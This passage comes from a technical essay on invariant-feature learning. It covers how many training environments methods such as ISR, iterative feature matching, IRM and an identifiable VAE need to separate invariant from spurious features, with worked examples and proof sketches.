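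Five environments give ten pairs, but these help less than ten independent estimates would. Each environment appears in four pairs, so an error in its covariance affects all four.

Averaging also does not correct for pairs that miss a spurious direction. Suppose three environments have spurious covariances diag(1, 1), diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). Pairing the first with either of the others exposes only one spurious feature, while pairing the second and third exposes both. All three pairs pass the test in step 1, which checks only whether the covariances differ, so the average combines one correct subspace with two that may be wrong. With exact data, it would be better to choose the pair whose covariance difference has the most nonzero eigenvalues.

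The number of nonzero eigenvalues would also give d_s if the model held and the data were unlimited. For features from neural networks, d_s is unknown, so Wang and colleagues tune it. The method works best when a clear gap separates the small eigenvalues from the large ones, and Zhou and colleagues list such a gap among their conditions for efficient recovery.

### Why one environment is never enough

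In this model, no algorithm can always recover the invariant features from fewer than two environments. In a single environment, the invariant and spurious features can swap roles without changing the data. Any algorithm must then return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

At least two environments are therefore necessary, but two are enough only if the pair is favorable. In the original version of the worked example, where the spurious variances were equal, every method needs a third environment.

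## Iterative feature matching with logarithmically many environments

ISR-Cov subtracts one covariance matrix from another. A more common approach is to search for features whose covariance is the same in every environment. CORAL (correlation alignment), a popular method for training neural networks, does this by adding a penalty to the loss when the features' means or covariances differ between environments. Such methods do well on benchmarks, but none had a proven guarantee in any concrete model until Chen and colleagues proved one for iterative feature matching (IFM), a simplified relative of CORAL that works in rounds.

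### The assumption about spurious covariances

The theorem uses the same data model as the paper's two-environment algorithm. The spurious covariance in environment e is

Σ_e = M_e + G_eG_eᵀ,

where M_e is an arbitrary covariance matrix and G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix of independent standard normal entries, drawn separately for each environment. The squared norm of every M_e must also stay below some bound D, though the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of D.

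An adversary may choose the matrices M_e and could make them identical, in which case all the differences come from the random parts. Adding random noise to a worst case rules out coincidences that a pure worst case would allow. This approach comes from the study of algorithms, where it is called smoothed analysis.

Each diagonal entry of G_eG_eᵀ is a sum of d_s squared normal variables, so with 1,000 spurious features the noise adds about 1,000 to the variance of each. The variance of any one feature would typically differ by about 63 between two environments with the same M_e. The noise is minor only if M_e is much larger.

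### The algorithm

IFM starts from all of x and repeats the first three steps until d_c dimensions remain.

1. Draw a group of environments at random from those not yet used.
2. Find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the data of each class have the same covariance matrix in every environment of the group.
3. Project the data onto those directions and discard the rest.
4. When only d_c dimensions are left, fit a classifier to them by ERM, using all the environments.

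Step 2 looks for the largest set so that IFM keeps all the invariant features. Suppose a set of directions matches but leaves out part of the invariant subspace. We can then add a direction p that is perpendicular to every column of B. The feature p·x contains nothing spurious, so its variance and its covariances with the other features are the same in every environment, and the enlarged set still matches. The largest set therefore contains every such direction.

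The user has to supply d_c. If the value is too high, the algorithm can stop while spurious features remain, and if it is too low, the algorithm runs out of environments before reaching it. With exact covariances, the algorithm could do without d_c. Under the assumption, every new group of environments removes at least one dimension as long as any spurious dimension is left, so the algorithm could stop at the first group that removes none.

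The search in step 2 is harder than any step in ISR, which only needs to compute eigenvectors. Chen and colleagues use a binary search over the number of dimensions. For each candidate number, they start from a random projection and run gradient descent on the mismatch between covariances until the mismatch is close to zero or the attempt fails. The theorem assumes that this search always finds the largest set. If gradient descent misses a match, the algorithm selects too few dimensions and may lose an invariant feature.

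### Why at most half of the spurious dimensions survive a round

Take a group of two environments and let Δ be the difference between their spurious covariances. A spurious feature q·z_e has the same variance in both if

qᵀΔq = 0.

ISR-Cov keeps q only if Δq = 0, which is a much stricter test than the matching condition qᵀΔq = 0. In the earlier example, two spurious features swap variances of 1 and 4, so Δ = diag(3, −3). The sum of the features, q = (1, 1), passes the matching test because qᵀΔq = 3 − 3 = 0, but ISR-Cov rejects it because Δq = (3, −3).

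The difference of the features, (1, −1), also passes. But IFM matches whole covariance matrices, and the covariance between the sum and the difference changes, so IFM keeps one of the two spurious dimensions and removes the other.

The same limit of one half holds in general. Suppose k independent spurious directions match as a set, meaning qᵀΔq' = 0 for every pair q, q' among them.

- Multiply each of the k directions by Δ. If Δ is non-singular, the k products are independent too.
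- Each product is perpendicular to all k original directions, since that is what qᵀΔq' = 0 says.
- Only d_s − k dimensions are perpendicular to the original directions, so k ≤ d_s − k.

Hence k is at most d_s/2. The exact maximum is the smaller of the number of positive eigenvalues of Δ and the number of negative ones. In a surviving direction, an increase in variance must cancel a decrease, as happens in (1, 1) above.

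If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, no spurious dimensions survive and one pair of environments is enough. This happens in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues whenever the spurious variances differ, because Δ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Feature matching needs many environments only when some spurious directions become more variable and others less. The random matrices G_e usually produce about equal numbers of each, so if they dominate the covariances, close to half of the spurious dimensions survive.

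### From 1,000 spurious dimensions to none

The second round starts with the features kept after the first and compares two new environments. The new difference, restricted to the k remaining spurious dimensions, is a k × k matrix. It is non-singular with probability one because its random part is independent of the first round. At most k/2 spurious dimensions remain after the second round, and so on.

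With 1,000 spurious dimensions, the largest numbers that can remain after each round are 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0, so ten rounds of two environments each are enough to remove them all. Doubling the number of spurious dimensions adds one round. A million of them would therefore take 20 rounds and 40 environments, while linear IRM would need more than a million environments.

This halving argument is simpler than the proof in the paper, and it applies only when the covariances are exact and the matches perfect.

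### Why each round needs fresh environments

A second round on the same two environments would leave the surviving features unchanged. They already match in both environments, so the largest matching set is all of them.

A less obvious problem arises if the algorithm uses all the environments when making its first choice. The following example has three uncorrelated spurious features in three environments.

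| | Variance of feature 1 | Variance of feature 2 | Variance of feature 3 | Variance of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Environment 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Environment 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |

Between environments 1 and 2, Δ = diag(3, 1, −4). It has one negative eigenvalue, so one spurious dimension survives. Infinitely many directions could fill it, namely any (a, b, c) with 3a² + b² = 4c². An algorithm given only these two environments might pick (0, 2, 1), which has variance 25 in both. Its variance in environment 3 is 35, so the next round removes it.

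Only four of the infinitely many candidates also match in environment 3: (1, 1, 1) and the three others that differ from it in the signs of the entries. An algorithm that chooses after seeing environments 1 and 2 would pick one of these four only by chance, but one that matches all three environments at once will pick one of them and so keep a spurious feature.

Adding environments doesn't quickly solve this. Matching E environments at once imposes E − 1 quadratic equations on a direction in d_s dimensions, and these can have a solution as long as E is at most d_s. So even when 20 environments are enough for IFM, there can be spurious directions that match in all 20. IFM avoids them because it fixes a projection in the first round, without using most of the environments. Chen and colleagues describe the environments in joint training as "colluding" to create a misleading solution. In their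 proof, the result for later rounds assumes a projection fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover one computed from the same environments.

Matching everything at once can require many environments, as earlier work on stationary subspace analysis shows. *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions* (2011) describes that method as looking for one projection that makes the means and covariances of all periods, which play the role of environments, as similar as possible. Király and Larsen found that, for generic data and allowing complex solutions, about 2d_s/d_c periods determine the projection, where d_s and d_c are the numbers of changing and constant dimensions. With 1,000 changing and 10 constant dimensions, that is roughly 200 periods.

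We can get close to this number by counting unknowns and equations. Choosing a d_c-dimensional subspace takes d_c·d_s numbers, and each additional period supplies d_c(d_c + 1)/2 equations, one for each distinct entry of a symmetric matrix. Chen and colleagues give a rougher count of (d_c + d_s)/d_c, about half as many, because they treat all d_c² entries as separate equations. Data consist of real numbers, so fewer periods than Király and Larsen's count may be enough in practice, but the method still needs far more than 20.

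The halving argument does not require a completely separate group of environments in each round. Comparing one old environment with one new one would be enough, since the new one has its own random matrix. For 1,000 spurious dimensions, that would reduce the number of environments from 20 to 11.

### The covering proof and its extra logarithms

The halving argument does not cover near matches. If Δ has an eigenvalue close to zero, the corresponding spurious direction almost matches, and a real algorithm could accept it because it stops when the mismatch is small. The proof by Chen and colleagues handles this by showing that every large set of spurious directions fails to match by a clear margin.

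The central result is their Lemma 5.2. Let k be between 2 and d_s/2. Suppose that the number of environments in the first group is at least a constant times

(d_s − k)/(k − 1) · max{1, log(D/((k − 1)d_s)), log(d_s/(k − 1))}.

Then, except with probability on the order of e^(−d_s), no set of k perpendicular spurious directions has the same covariance matrix in every environment in the group. For d_s = 1,000 and k = 500, the fraction is almost exactly 1, and so is the maximum unless D exceeds about 1.4 million. A constant number of environments therefore removes half of the dimensions, as in the halving argument, though the paper doesn't give the constant.

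The formula comes from weighing the number of candidate sets against the chance that any one of them matches.

1. Fix one set of k directions and pair up the environments. Each pair gives a k × k matrix of covariance differences, with k(k − 1) entries off the diagonal. The chance that these are all small in every pair falls exponentially with E·k(k − 1).
2. There are infinitely many possible sets, so choose a finite collection, called a cover, such that every set is close to a member of it. The subspaces of dimension k have k(d_s − k) degrees of freedom, and the size of the cover is exponential in that number times a logarithm.
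3. Add up the failure probabilities over the cover. The total is tiny if E·k(k − 1) is larger than k(d_s − k) times the logarithm, and dividing by k(k − 1) gives the condition in the lemma.
4. Extend the result from the cover to all sets. The mismatch must not change much between neighbors, which is why the proof needs the bound D.

The same number of degrees of freedom appears when environments are plentiful and data are limited. Zhou and colleagues find that the lowest possible error in estimating a k-dimensional invariant subspace of d-dimensional data depends on k(d − k) relative to the total number of examples.

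The logarithms matter more in later rounds. When k has fallen to 2, log(d_s/(k − 1)) is about 6.9 for 1,000 spurious dimensions. The proof therefore allows each group on the order of log d_s environments, plus a term for D. There are also on the order of log d_s rounds, so the total is on the order of (log d_s)². The theorem's notation hides logarithmic factors in the size of each group, and the paper then states the total as O(log d_s). Strictly, that is the number of rounds. The halving argument suggests that the number of environments can also be logarithmic, at least with exact covariances.

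Lemma 5.2 doesn't cover k = 1, so the proof removes the last one or two spurious dimensions separately, with a group of three environments. In a plane, matching the first two environments leaves at most four unit vectors, and the third excludes all of them with probability one.

### ERM and IRM under the same assumption

Chen and colleagues prove a negative result for both ERM and IRM, even though random covariances give a learner more information than the original model did and so might have let both methods succeed with fewer environments.

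The result for ERM concerns cases where the invariant features have variance σ_1² in every direction and M_e = σ_2²I. Consider any linear classifier whose accuracy in every training environment is at least

Φ(2‖μ_c‖/min(σ_1, σ_2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If we reverse the spurious means, this classifier is wrong at least half the time in every environment. The threshold is what a classifier could reach with a signal twice as strong as the invariant features can provide. At least half of its signal must then come from the spurious features, and after the reversal that half cancels the rest or outweighs it.

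The theorem does not prove that ERM reaches the threshold, but the authors argue that this is easy when invariant features are a small part of the data. With 10 invariant and 990 spurious dimensions, a total mean of length 1 spread evenly over them, and σ_1 = σ_2 = 1, the threshold is only 58%. But this estimate leaves out the variance that G_eG_eᵀ adds. In any two such environments, every spurious direction almost certainly has a variance of at least about 85 in one of them. No linear classifier can then be more than 56% accurate in both, so the theorem doesn't apply.

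It does apply if the spurious means are much longer. If their length is about 31, an average of 1 per feature, using the sum of the two mean vectors as weights gives a classifier that is about 76% accurate in both environments. So the theorem shows that ERM can fail badly under this assumption when the spurious signal is strong.

The theorem is also stated for E ≤ d_s, but the proof doesn't use this condition. The condition only affects whether such a classifier is likely to exist. If the spurious means are linearly independent and there are at most d_s of them, some spurious direction has the same positive mean in every training environment.

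For IRM the result is firmer. If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is always a nonzero vector u with

uᵀΣ_e u = u·μ_e in every training environment.

The best weight on the feature u·z_e is twice its mean divided by its variance. This equals 2 in every environment, so the feature passes IRM's test. In the original model, each environment gave a linear equation for such a feature. With general covariances, the equations are quadratic, so counting unknowns no longer proves that a solution exists.

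The proof uses geometry instead. For each environment, the vectors u that satisfy the equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. The origin corresponds to a feature that is always zero, so a useful solution common to all environments requires the ellipsoids to share another point.

In two dimensions, two ellipses pass through the origin and cross there at an angle, because μ_1 and μ_2 point in different directions. A closed curve that enters an ellipse must also leave it, so the two ellipses meet again at another point. In d_s dimensions, all but one of the ellipsoids generally intersect in closed curves, and these must cross the last ellipsoid an even number of times. A limiting argument covers the exceptional cases.

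Here is an example with two spurious features, uncorrelated within each class:

- environment 1 has means (3, 0) and variances 1 and 2;
- environment 2 has means (0, 5) and variances 4 and 1.

The ellipses u_1² + 2u_2² = 3u_1 and 4u_1² + u_2² = 5u_2 intersect at the origin and at (1, 1). The sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 3 in the first environment, and mean 5 and variance 5 in the second. IRM accepts the sum because it checks only the ratio of mean to variance, which is the same in both environments. Covariance matching rejects the sum because its variance changes. It would accept the direction (1, √3), which has variance 7 in both environments, and leave it for the next group.

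Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that ERM and IRM "can fail" with too few environments. For IRM, the claim could be stronger. A representation can keep u·z_e alongside all the invariant features, and since the two parts are independent within a class, the best weights on both are the same in every environment. As in the original model, the extra feature lowers the training loss, so this representation does better on IRM's objective than the invariant features alone whenever the theorem's conditions hold.

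### CORAL, and what the logarithm measures

The IFM paper presents its theorem as support for feature matching in general. Of the methods used in practice, CORAL is the most similar to IFM, but the two differ in ways that matter for the proof.

CORAL trains its features and classifier together, while IFM chooses features without regard to how well they predict the label. CORAL also doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular and of unit length, as IFM does, so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its features without removing anything spurious. If it multiplies all its features by 0.1, their covariances shrink by a factor of 100 and the squared differences between covariances by a factor of 10,000. The classifier can then multiply its weights by ten to keep the predictions the same.

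In its usual form, CORAL also matches only the last layer of the network and uses all the environments at once. The logarithmic count depends on matching features over several rounds, with different environments in each, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to CORAL. Chen and colleagues suggest a closer analogue of IFM for neural networks, which matches features at several layers of decreasing width and uses a different group of environments for each layer.

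The theorem also falls short of its purpose. Under the same assumption on the covariances, two environments are enough if the learner subtracts one covariance from the other, as the algorithm in the paper's appendix does. For a group of two environments, we can find the largest matching set from the eigenvectors of this difference. It consists of the directions with eigenvalue zero, which are the correct answer, and some combinations that balance a positive eigenvalue against a negative one. IFM includes these combinations and then uses the remaining rounds to remove them.

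Subtraction does better because it requires a feature's covariance with all other features, including those the method will discard, to stay the same across environments. Matching compares the retained features only with each other. Feature matching therefore needs logarithmically many environments, but the problem itself can be solved with fewer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to explain why matching may beat ERM and IRM "rather than to solve a specific data model". They studied the weaker method because people already apply it to many kinds of neural networks and to real datasets. A matching penalty can be applied to any layer of a network, whether or not the spurious features occupy a linear subspace there.

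That is a fair reason to want a theory of matching, but the theorem explains only a little of its success. According to the paper, standard image benchmarks such as PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) contain four to six environments. With two environments per round, six allow three rounds, which are guaranteed to remove at most seven spurious dimensions. With one new environment per round, the limit would be 31. The paper says that style differences between such environments are likely to be high-dimensional.

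## Random and structured shifts in spurious features

The environment counts so far differ partly because some methods use more of the data than others, and partly because the proofs make different assumptions about how spurious features shift between environments.

| Assumption about the shift | Numbers describing the shift in one environment, if d_s = 1,000 | Environments needed | What breaks it |
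|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious means in general position | 1,000 | d_s + 1 for ISR-Mean, more than d_s for linear IRM | all the means lie on one line |
| One variance for all spurious dimensions | 1 | 2 for ISR-Cov | only some features change their variance |
| Full-rank Gaussian noise in every covariance | 500,500 | of the order of log d_s for IFM, 2 for subtraction | covariances differ in only a few directions |

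A single shared variance is the most rigid of these assumptions, yet it requires the fewest training environments. A fixed pattern of shifts can therefore help as much as random shifts, provided that it covers every spurious direction, and is a problem only when it misses some.

### What random noise rules out

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear optimization problems, is fast in practice. On some specially constructed inputs, the algorithm takes exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng showed that after a small random change to any input, the expected number of steps is polynomial.

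In the IFM theorem of Chen and colleagues, the small change is the random noise G_eG_eᵀ. Their assumption rules out a shift confined to 10 of 1,000 spurious directions, because the noise also moves the other 990.

The theorem gives each entry of G_e a standard deviation of 1, but the noise can be weaker because the units of the features are arbitrary. If the standard deviation were s, dividing the spurious features by s would restore the theorem's form and raise the bound D by a factor of 1/s⁴. The number of environments depends on D only through log D, and s = 0.01 adds only about 18 to that logarithm.

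With finite data, weak noise is much less useful. For 1,000 spurious features and s = 0.01, the noise typically changes a feature's variance by about 0.006 between two environments. If that variance is about 1, the sampling error is that large even with 100,000 examples per environment.

### A line of means that hides a direction

Suppose there are two spurious features with variance 1 and three environments with spurious means (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The sum of the two features has mean 2y and variance 2 in all three. The same is true of any other environment with its mean on the same line, so no number of them will reveal that the direction (1, 1) is spurious. Something like this could happen if the features measured how much of a photograph is grass and how much is sand, and the total was always the same.

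If we add an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, ISR-Mean fails as it did in the earlier example with two environments. The classifier is 96% accurate on the line but 28% accurate at (−1, −1), and having a thousand environments on the line would not change this.

Zhou and colleagues define a matrix that detects this problem. The *environment-difference matrix* adds up the differences between all pairs of spurious means:

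F = Σ_{e<e'} (μ_e − μ_e')(μ_e − μ_e')ᵀ.

For any direction q, qᵀFq is the sum of the squared differences between q·μ_e and q·μ_e' over all pairs of environments. It is zero exactly when q·μ_e is the same in every environment. In the example, F has eigenvalues 12 and 0, and (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

The other measure, the *separation* γ, is based on the single spurious feature whose average varies most across environments, for given values of the invariant features. γ is the root mean square of the range of that average, taken over the values of the invariant features. If environments only shift the means, γ is the largest difference in any one spurious feature's mean between any two environments.

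On the line, γ is 2, which looks adequate even though one direction never moves. The value of γ also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 2.83, although the environments and the eigenvalues of F stay the same. Zhou and colleagues warn that γ can't guarantee that every direction has moved, and they recommend using the smallest eigenvalue of F to check this.

The rank of F, the number of independent directions it covers, can't exceed E − 1, because all other differences between environments are linear combinations of the E − 1 differences from the first environment. Full rank therefore requires at least d_s + 1 environments, the same minimum as for ISR-Mean.

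Zhou and colleagues prove that full rank is sufficient, apart from exact coincidences, in a model where environments change only how strongly the label affects the spurious features. They add that fewer environments might be enough if the variation is structured, but this can't be right within that model. If the relation between direction q and the label is the same in every environment, replacing one invariant direction with q gives another subspace of the same size whose relation to the label is also constant, and further information would be needed to tell the two subspaces apart.

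The smallest eigenvalue also shows why diversity matters more than number. Dividing F by E gives the total squared spread of the means around their average. For the well-separated means (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), this spread is at least 4 in every direction. If the environments instead lie near the original line, with random deviations of about 0.01, three environments still satisfy the theorem for ISR-Mean with probability one. However, reaching a spread of 4 in the direction (1, 1) would take about 40,000 environments.

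### Shifts driven by a few hidden factors

The line of means is a special case of a pattern that may be common. Suppose that scans from different hospitals differ only in brightness, resolution and the patient's position, and that these three factors together affect 1,000 spurious features. In general, with m factors,

μ_e = μ_0 + L h_e,

where h_e lists the values of the factors in environment e, and the m independent columns of L give their effects on the spurious features. The differences between environments are L(h_e − h_1), which always lie in the m-dimensional space of the columns of L. If the factor values are affinely independent, m + 1 environments expose that whole space. Four suitable hospitals would be enough for the three factors, and a five-hundredth would reveal nothing new.

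Two environments can be enough if they change the covariance of the factors instead of their means. The difference between the spurious covariances is L(T_e − T_e')Lᵀ, where T_e is the covariance of the factors in environment e. Subtracting the covariances recovers all m directions if T_e − T_e' is invertible, and it can't recover any others.

In the hospital example, 997 spurious directions remain, and a classifier will use any that help predict the label. This does no harm if new hospitals differ only in the same three factors. But if a new hospital stores its scans in a different compressed format, this fourth factor may move some of the directions the classifier relies on.

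A user can't detect this from the training data. As environments are added, the number of positive eigenvalues in ISR-Mean stops growing at m, just as it would if there were only m spurious dimensions and the method had found them all.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, use the term "spurious invariant features" for features that have the same distribution in every training domain but a different one in some new domain. In their example, every cat in training is black and every dog is white, but the new domain contains white cats and black dogs. Their upper bound on the error in a new domain includes a term proportional to the largest gap between these features' probability densities in training and in the new domain, so the term is zero if the densities stay the same.

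Their definition doesn't quite fit their example because it compares the distribution of a feature without regard to the label. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black both in training and afterwards, so color would count as truly invariant. Comparing the distributions within each class, as the linear Gaussian model does, fixes this.

### Two answers until a third environment decides

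Ambiguity is easiest to see when the features are not mixed and the learner only has to choose which ones to use. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assigns a probability to each possible set of features. For each set, it fits one model of the outcome to the pooled data and a separate model to each environment. A set loses probability when the separate models fit much better, because the set's relation to the outcome must then differ between environments.

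Three examples each have two features, x_1 and x_2, and an outcome y. The mean of x_1 is 0, 2 and 5 in the three environments. In examples A and C, y is x_1 + 0.5 plus noise. In example B, y is x_1 + x_2 + 0.1 plus noise. All the noise in the examples has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Example | x_2 in environments 1 and 2, before noise | x_2 in environment 3, before noise | Sets that pass in the first two | Set that passes in all three |
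|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y + 0.1 in both | x_1 + y + 0.1 | {x_1} and {x_1, x_2} | {x_1} |
| B | 0.5 in both | −0.5 | {x_1} and {x_1, x_2} | {x_1, x_2} |
| C | x_1 + 0.1, then −2x_1 + 0.1 | x_1 + y | {x_1} and {x_1, x_2} | {x_1} |

With 200 examples from each of two environments, the method split its probability between the two sets. With a third environment, it concentrated its probability on the correct set.

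Guessing does more harm in example A than in example C. In example A, a model that uses both features lowers the typical error in the first two environments from 0.10 to 0.07, but its predictions are off by about 2.5 in the third. In example C, x_2 adds no useful information beyond x_1 in the first two environments, so a model fitted there gives x_2 no weight and still works in the third.

Example B shows that the smaller set is not always safer. A model that uses only x_1 absorbs the constant average of x_2 into its intercept, so its predictions are off by 1 when that average changes. Invariant causal prediction, an older method that keeps only the features common to every set that passes, would use only x_1 here. When environments are few, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how probable each feature is instead of choosing one set.

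The third environment settles each case because it changes something that the first two left unchanged. In example A, another environment with a new average for x_1 but the same rule for x_2 would not have ruled out either set. For each wrong set, Wu and colleagues measure the average discrepancy between the separate models and the pooled one. They call the smallest of these discrepancies μ_min, and like the smallest eigenvalue of F, it describes the wrong answer that is hardest to exclude. With n examples from each of E environments, the probability left on wrong sets shrinks roughly like e^(−κnEμ_min), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. More environments speed this up, but a wrong set with no discrepancy keeps its share of the probability however much data arrives.

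### Useful features that also drift

The opposite failure is to discard a useful feature. Suppose a measure of animal shape has a class mean of 2 in one country and 1.9 in another, with variance 1. It classifies 98% of animals correctly in the first country and 97% in the second. A method that requires exact invariance will reject this feature, given enough data to detect the change. If the only remaining feature is 84% accurate, rejecting the shape measure lowers accuracy in the second country by 13 points. With the shape measure, accuracy would drop by less than one point between countries.

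More environments make this failure more likely. A feature stays in the invariant set only if it matches in every environment, so each new environment can remove features from the set but never add any. The theorems rule this failure out by assuming that some features are exactly invariant. Wang, Bai and colleagues also assume that these features completely determine the label. They acknowledge the limitation that this excludes features that vary between domains but still help prediction.

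A method can instead tolerate some drift. When no set of features is exactly invariant, the approach of Wu and colleagues favors the set that comes closest. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut*, discussed below, shrinks features along the directions that separate its domains. It doesn't remove those directions entirely because they may also carry information about the class. Shrinking gives little protection with a linear classifier, which can undo it by using larger weights unless training penalizes large weights.

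### How many directions real shifts occupy

Little direct evidence shows how many directions real shifts occupy in neural network features. In a benchmark with four environments, the average features of each class can shift along at most three directions, so a low count there would not show that real shifts occupy few directions.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that shifts in spurious features are structured. It studies image classifiers that learn new classes over time and use synthetic images in place of old photographs. Such a classifier tends to assign every real photograph to a new class, because only the new classes had real photographs in training. To remove this cue, the method finds the main direction in which real and synthetic images differ within each class,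 then combines these directions into a small shared set. With this correction and a further step that aligns the two kinds of image, the method did better on four datasets than others that store no old photographs. A shift concentrated in a few directions would explain why the correction helps. But one fixed generator produced all the synthetic images, so the shift had a single common cause.

*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (2023) examines features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, for three datasets unlike its training data. The features have low rank, so nearly all their variation lies in relatively few directions. In directions where two environments both have almost no variance, their covariances can't differ much, so substantial noise in every direction of the feature space is unlikely. However, the paper measures variation within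 datasets, and the shift between them could still fill all the directions that the features use.

Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of learned features by how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments, and report the median. On Waterbirds, a benchmark where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, the median is 0.22 when the environments share a strong background bias and 0.42 when they don't. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rises from 74% to 86% with IRM. It also rises with ERM, from 68% to 84%, so much of the gain probably comes from weakening the misleading clue rather than from better use of diverse environments. The median also doesn't measure how many directions the correlations vary in, since one hidden factor can affect every feature in a network.

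### The case for randomness, and the case against

Assuming random shifts is reasonable even if the shifts aren't exactly Gaussian. Two hospitals, for example, differ in many small ways, and those differences are unlikely to all cancel along some direction. The assumption also allows large structured differences, as long as a little independent noise remains in every direction.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, give this view some empirical support. They model each environment as a version of one common distribution in which many small random changes make some outcomes more likely and others less. Under their model, the resulting shifts in different statistics should be linearly related between related environments. They tested this on gene activity in 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as an environment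 and comparing 1,000 random pairs of genes. Some tissues showed a clear linear relationship (R² of 0.708 in one case), while others showed almost none (0.017). A few causes shared by related tissues could produce similar patterns, so the linear relationships alone don't establish that the changes are numerous and small.

These data are also evidence against the independence that Chen and colleagues assume. An R² of 0.708 corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. If the random changes in two environments are equally strong and have this correlation, the variance of their difference is only 16% of what it would be if they were independent. The smaller variance doesn't invalidate a count based on exact covariances, but it makes the differences harder to detect.

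A more basic objection is that the theorem needs noise in every spurious direction and none in the invariant ones. Many small differences between hospitals would probably affect the invariant directions too. Jeong and Rothenhäusler say that under dense shifts there may be no invariant representation. They instead give more weight to whole datasets that resemble the target, which requires unlabeled data from the target. When they predicted incomes in Texas or Washington from Californian data, this weighting kept the error low after they added data from Puerto Rico.

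I find it most plausible that environments differ through a mixture of a few large factors and small changes in every direction, including the useful ones. A method that required exact invariance would then keep no features. One that tolerated small changes would keep the useful features, but also any spurious directions that only the small changes had moved in training. It would remove only the directions that the large factors move, and would remain vulnerable to any new factor at deployment.

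## Nonlinear data and exponential-family latent variable models

The environment counts for the linear model depend on spurious features moving the data only along d_s fixed directions. Nonlinear mixing removes that limit. Suppose one invariant and one spurious feature produce the data x_1 = z_c + z_e² and x_2 = z_e. The mixing loses no information, since z_c = x_1 − x_2². But as μ_e changes while σ_e stays fixed, the class averages move along a parabola instead of a line. With two environments, enough in the linear model, ISR-Mean keeps a feature that still contains z_e. With a third, the averages vary in both directions, and ISR-Mean discards everything.

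### Why IRM fails with a nonlinear representation

IRM can use a nonlinear representation, and x_1 − x_2² would be the right one here. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that allowing nonlinear representations also allows a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They build this predictor in two parts.

- Around the spurious mean of each class in each training environment, draw a ball large enough to hold almost all of that class's examples. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only z_c.
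- Outside the balls, it uses both z_c and z_e, with the weights that ERM would choose.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the optimal invariant predictor, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as d_s grows. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius 39, at most about 3 in 100 trillion training examples fall outside the balls. If every spurious mean in a new environment differs by 1 from its value at each ball's center, a typical new example lies about 45 from every center, so the predictor almost always uses the spurious features. If the new environment also reverses their correlation with the label strongly enough, the error rate is close to 97.5% or higher.

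Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that each new environment removes a degree of freedom when representations are linear, but not when they are nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, a new environment only adds more balls, and the guarantee holds again only when the balls roughly cover the space of possible environments.

The theorem assumes only that the mixing loses no information, so it also covers linear data. The problem comes from leaving the representation unrestricted. The theorem proves only that such a contrived function exists, and gradient descent on a neural network may never find it. But nothing in the IRM objective discourages this solution, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM. A guarantee for nonlinear data therefore needs some further restriction, such as a model of how hidden variables produce the data.

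### Why one environment does not determine the hidden variables

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden variables from observed mixtures of them. If the mixing is nonlinear and there is only one environment, the problem has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to each other. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) cites a 1999 proof of this.

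The simplest case has two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives a new pair with the same distribution. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces the same data from the new pair as the original function does from the old one. The same construction works for variables with other distributions, because we can transform each one into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform back.

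A second environment can reveal the rotation. If the variances there are 1 and 4, the rotated variables have covariance −1.5, so they are no longer independent. Identifiability proofs for nonlinear data use such changes between environments to rule out alternative descriptions.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks, a decoder that turns hidden variables into data and an encoder that estimates the hidden variables from data. Training maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the data. An ordinary VAE gives the hidden variables one fixed distribution, so it has the rotation problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) solves this by letting that distribution depend on a second observed variable u, such as a class label, a time period or an environment. The hidden variables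 must be independent of each other given u.

Their proof requires each hidden variable to have a distribution from an *exponential family*, which has the form

p(z | u) = Q(z)/Z(u) · exp(T_1(z)λ_1(u) + … + T_k(z)λ_k(u)).

The functions T_j, called sufficient statistics, are the same for every u. The coefficients λ_j, called natural parameters, depend on u, and Z(u) makes the total probability 1. A Gaussian with mean m and variance v has sufficient statistics z and z², with natural parameters m/v and −1/(2v).

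Suppose two models with n hidden variables each give exactly the same distribution of x for every u. The first recovers z from x and the second recovers ẑ. After removing the observation noise, the log density of x in the first model is

log |J(x)| + log Q(z) − log Z(u) + T(z)·λ(u),

where J describes how the mixing stretches space, and T and λ now list all nk statistics and parameters. The second model gives the same total. Subtracting the equation for a reference value u_0 from the one for u_l removes J and Q, since neither depends on u:

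T(z)·[λ(u_l) − λ(u_0)] = T̂(ẑ)·[λ̂(u_l) − λ̂(u_0)] + b_l,

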